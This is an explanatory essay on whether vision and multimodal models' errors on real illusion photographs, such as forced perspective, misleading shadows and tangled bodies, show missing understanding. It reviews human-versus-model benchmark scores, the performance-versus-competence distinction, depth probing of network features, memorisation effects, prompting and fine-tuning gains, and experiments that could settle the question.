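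All the segmentation models in that test failed on the same 48 percent of pictures, which is better evidence for the argument. But the models all learned from COCO's outlines, so the failures may come from a gap in their shared training rather than a limit of learned recognition in general.

### People misread these photographs too

Borji didn't measure how well people do, but he described the overlapping scenes as hard even for them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured human performance in *IllusionBench+*. Their collection includes 597 real photographs that create an illusion, such as a man who seems about to drink from a giant beer can, and 245 pictures without an illusion. Two people answered questions about a sample of 200 pictures from the whole collection, and GPT-4o answered questions about every picture in it.

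| Viewer and question type | No illusion | Real scene with an illusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, true or false | 97.9 | 90.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, true or false | 85.3 | 80.8 | 4.5 |
| People, multiple choice | 92.8 | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 82.6 | 76.2 | 6.4 |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Zhang and colleagues.*

People did better throughout, but the illusions lowered their scores about as much as GPT-4o's. With only two people tested, the differences between the drops mean little. Still, the results suggest that these photographs are harder for people too.

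Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, chose only photographs that people misread at first. Three annotators reported their first impressions of each picture, and the team kept the photograph only if those impressions matched a misreading that the uploader had described.

The argument can still hold if the claim is that people usually reach the right interpretation after a while and models don't. That is plausible, since people with unlimited time named almost all of the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' study. But it compares a person's considered answer with a model's immediate one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

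### Are human illusions out-of-distribution errors?

On one view, the models' failures are the same kind of error as human illusions. Evolution and experience have fitted human vision to ordinary scenes, in which touching parts usually belong to one body and light usually comes from above. Illusions occur when a scene breaks one of these patterns. People who mistake a shadow for a skirt still have a concept of shadows, so a similar mistake by a network doesn't prove that it lacks one.

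If this view is right, illusions should vary with what people have seen. Some studies report that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, is weaker in some cultures than in others. That fits the prediction, though cultures differ in many other ways.

The view doesn't cover every illusion, because many occur in ordinary conditions. A white cup in shadow can send less light to the eye than a grey cup in the sun, yet it still looks white because human vision corrects for the shadow. The correction gives the right answer about the cup's colour, and only counts as an error if someone asks which patch of the photograph is brighter.

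Other mistakes come from ambiguity rather than rarity. Suppose a dark shape below a woman's waist is a skirt in 95 out of 100 similar pictures and a shadow in the other five. If nothing else in the pictures distinguishes the two, the best guess is "skirt" every time, and it is wrong five times. A million more such pictures would only make the 95 percent estimate more precise. To do better, a viewer needs another clue, such as a hem or the direction of the light.

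People often notice that something is odd and look again, whereas most detectors that miss a face return no box and don't recheck the image. The comparison with human illusions therefore explains the initial mistake better than it explains why the detector doesn't correct it. The comparison is also hard to test, because researchers can't list the scenes a person has seen the way they can search a training set.

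### Performance and competence

Models could do worse than people and still have the relevant knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Other limits, such as poor memory or a badly chosen task, can make a system perform worse than its knowledge would allow.

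Babies' clumsiness hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they look at it longer than at one resting on a surface, apparently because it surprises them. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one of them sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, this was much better evidence that he lacked the ability to learn grammar than a failure to speak would have been.

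Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image that fool a network are often invisible to people. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and they also misled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". People who had to choose from the same sort of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
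- Adapt the task to each of them. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops suddenly when the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks seemed to lack this sudden drop until researchers let them select their own patches.

The study of unusual poses shows the effect of applying the second of these rules. People who had only 40 milliseconds to look did little better than the networks. They knew just as much about canoes and corkscrews as people who had two seconds, so their errors came from the short viewing time.

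Some of SAM's errors could also come from the task, because a box around one of two entangled people is an ambiguous request.

How much a failure reveals about a model depends on how often a competent model would fail the same test. Suppose, with invented rates, that a network with no representation of depth fails on 80 percent of confusing photographs, and a network with one fails on 5 percent. If both kinds of network were equally likely beforehand, a single failure raises the probability that the network has no representation of depth to 94 percent. But if vague prompts and output rules make even the competent network fail on 50 percent, that probability is only 62 percent. A failure therefore means little until testers have ruled out such obstacles.

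In one experiment, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one drawn shape enclosed another, but they stayed close to guessing when asked whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone considers this failure a real difference in ability, because both people and networks had to answer "same" or "different" and human eyesight was no advantage. However, the experiment used drawings and networks from before 2020.

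The distinction can also make a claim of competence too easy to defend, because a supporter can blame each new failure on an unidentified obstacle. To avoid this, the supporter has to name the obstacle, remove it and show that performance improves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

### Looking for depth inside the networks

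Researchers can look for competence more directly by examining a network's internal numbers. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 image networks, including SAM, for six clues that people use to judge depth: occlusion, shadows, the known sizes of objects, perspective, height relative to the horizon, and how textures look denser further away.

To test for occlusion, they gave each network a photograph and averaged its features over the visible part of one object:

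average features of the object = (sum of the features at its pixels) / (number of its pixels).

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that receives only this average, to predict whether something else partly hid the object. They left the image network unchanged, so if the probe succeeds on new photographs, the features must contain information about occlusion. For tasks with two objects, such as deciding which is larger in reality or whether a shadow belongs to a given object, the probe received the difference between their averages.

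As a control, Danier and colleagues replaced the features with pixel coordinates to test how well an object's position alone would predict the answer. They also tried the tasks themselves and got about 95 percent right.

Depth Anything V2, a network designed to estimate depth, did best overall. DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were also among the top five, although neither was trained on depth measurements. CLIP came last. SigLIP, which also learned by matching pictures to text but from about nine times as much data, did much better. No network did consistently well on all six clues.

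*Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) looked for information about surfaces the camera can't see in networks built to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. The researchers trained only a new output stage, which predicted the distance at each pixel to the first surface and to those behind it. The predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance 71.7 percent of the time with a network called VGGT and 78.9 percent with another called WM, compared with 56.4 percent for always predicting the average layout. These scores appear to include the visible surface, so they may overstate what the networks represent about hidden ones.

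SAM's features also contain information about object boundaries that its own decoder doesn't use, as VNS-SAM's better outlines of camouflaged animals showed.

The probes therefore show that some learned networks contain information about depth or occlusion, but not that the networks use it when they draw a mask or name an object. The probes also used mostly ordinary pictures. A network could estimate depth well in a picture of a normal street, where the ground connects near and far objects, and fail on a forced-perspective photograph in which the photographer has hidden the ground.

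### Frontier models on real confusing photographs

If the failures come from something that all learned models lack, the newest and largest models should fail too. Two 2026 collections of real photographs test this.

*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents MSIBench, a set of 904 photographs in which something looks different from what it is. In one, the surface of the milk in a full mug looks like the bottom of an upturned mug. A model that mistakes the milk for the bottom of the mug might plan to turn the mug over before inserting a straw, which would spill the milk. The test has true-or-false questions, open questions and 107 tasks that require a plan of action.

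IllusionReasoning, a collection by Zhao and colleagues, has 650 unedited photographs and more than 3,000 questions. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether the scene contains a real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 all had trouble with it.

| Model | MSIBench, true or false | MSIBench, open questions | MSIBench, plans | IllusionReasoning |
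|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.9 | 84.0 | 63.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 39.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 48.2 |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Yang and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues.*

Several of the strongest models of mid-2026 therefore still made many errors on such photographs. Their developers have since released newer models, which neither test covers.

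GPT-5.5's scores on MSIBench suggest that the scenes' false appearance misled it. If it had recognised half of the scenes and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 50 percent on the open questions and 75 percent on the true-or-false ones. It scored only 52 percent on the true-or-false questions, which suggests that it usually accepted the false appearance in the scenes it didn't recognise.

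Gemini led by a large margin on MSIBench, but the way the benchmark was made may have favoured it. Yang and colleagues used another Gemini model to draft the descriptions and questions, which people then corrected, and to judge the open answers and the plans. However, Gemini also led on the true-or-false questions, which needed no judge. On IllusionReasoning, where GPT-4o was the judge, a different Gemini model led GPT-5.5 by only 2 points.

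Neither collection has a human score, so we can't tell how far the models are behind people. The lower scores also don't mean that models have got worse since GPT-4o scored about 80 percent on *IllusionBench+*. MSIBench uses some photographs from that earlier collection, but its questions are different.

On average, the models in MSIBench did best when the borders between objects were unclear and worst when an unusual camera angle changed which way seemed to be up. In a photograph turned by 90 degrees, one model mistook a wall for the floor. In another photograph, a model mistook a shadow on a hippopotamus for black straps, much as people mistake a shadow for a skirt.

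### Correct answers from memory

Famous pictures are a further problem because a model may give the right answer without working it out from the image. The clearest evidence comes from drawn illusions. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that models overwhelmingly call a classic illusion real even when the drawing has been altered. In *IllusionBench+*, GPT-4o correctly answered 76.5 percent of the true-or-false questions about classic illusions, but only 50 percent of those about 19 edited versions.

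Better methods can reduce this problem. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, removed misleading context from the drawings, asked for a direct visual comparison and took a majority vote over five answers. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.5 percent right. But a drawing of two lines tests very little of what a model needs to tell two tangled bodies apart, so results on drawings, good or bad, don't show how a model will do on photographs.

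The models may also have memorised answers for real photographs. Yang and colleagues took many of theirs from Reddit and entertainment sites, where captions and comments often explain the trick. Zhao and colleagues chose real photographs partly to avoid memorised illusions, but they found the images by searching the web for "optical illusions in the real world". Memorisation would raise scores, so Gemini's 84 percent may be inflated, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 50 percent.

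### Would more data help?

GPT-5.5 improved without any new training when Yang and colleagues prompted it to inspect the visual evidence, work out how the objects relate to one another, and then infer the physical situation. Averaged over questions with and without an added description of the illusion, its score rose from 50.5 to 71.2 percent on the open-ended questions and from 51.3 to 67.8 percent on the true-or-false ones. The network had not changed, so much of its earlier failure came from not using abilities it already had. On average, the prompt did little for the three smaller open models, and two of them got slightly worse on the open-ended questions.

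Training helped the open models more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five of them on 1,630 tasks about locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions, using 600 photographs from MSIBench and 400 from COCO. Scores on the 304 held-back MSIBench photographs rose by 15 points on average. This is evidence that data can help at least somewhat. But most of the training photographs came from the same collection as the held-back ones, so the models may have partly learned what kind of trick to expect.

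Size alone seems to help much less. On IllusionReasoning, Qwen3.5 scored 57.3 percent with 397 billion parameters and 51.5 percent with 4 billion. Longer reasoning before answering had mixed effects in both studies. It raised GPT-5.5's scores by a few points on IllusionReasoning but lowered some of Qwen3.5's.

A weaker and more plausible version of the claim is that collecting more ordinary photographs fixes the failures very slowly. If each tenfold increase in photographs adds 10 points, as in the earlier example of the logarithmic trend, going from 60 to 90 percent takes 1,000 times as many. That would be a practical limit, which deliberately chosen photographs might overcome.

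### Results that would count against each view

The best argument that the models lack understanding is that their errors are inconsistent. On the Human Confusion Dataset, some segmentation models produced contradictory masks for the same object. On MSIBench, most models did worse at planning an action than at answering open questions, though planning is harder in itself. A system that used one representation of the whole scene for every task should contradict itself less often.

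Someone who doubts that the failures show a lack of understanding can point out that the networks' features contain information about depth and edges, that a better prompt recovered 20 points, and that people make similar mistakes at first. On this view, the failures show that the networks often don't use information they represent. The distinction may matter little to a user, since a robot that spills the milk has failed either way, but it affects which remedy is likely to work.

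An experiment could test whether a model fails because it doesn't represent depth or because it doesn't use the depth it represents. Researchers would take new, unpublished pairs of photographs, one in which a distant person seems to stand on a friend's palm and one taken a step to the side. They would train a probe for depth on ordinary pictures and then apply it to both. If the probe still placed the distant person far behind the palm in the aligned picture, it would be hard to argue that the network doesn't represent depth there. If the probe was right about the second picture but put the person on the palm in the first, while people with enough time got both right, the claim that the model represents depth but fails to use it would be much weaker.

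The researchers could then change the part of the network's features that the probe uses to estimate depth. If the outlines changed to match, the network must use that information to separate objects. If they stayed the same, the network would contain the information but not use it for the task, which would support Borji's conclusion even where the probe succeeds.

Researchers could test the claim that data can't cure the failures by checking whether training on one kind of confusing picture helps with another. For example, they could fine-tune a model on misleading shadows and overlapping bodies, then test it on forced perspective. A large gain would count strongly against the claim. The critics would have a much better case if accuracy rose only on the kinds of picture in the training set, however many kinds the researchers added.
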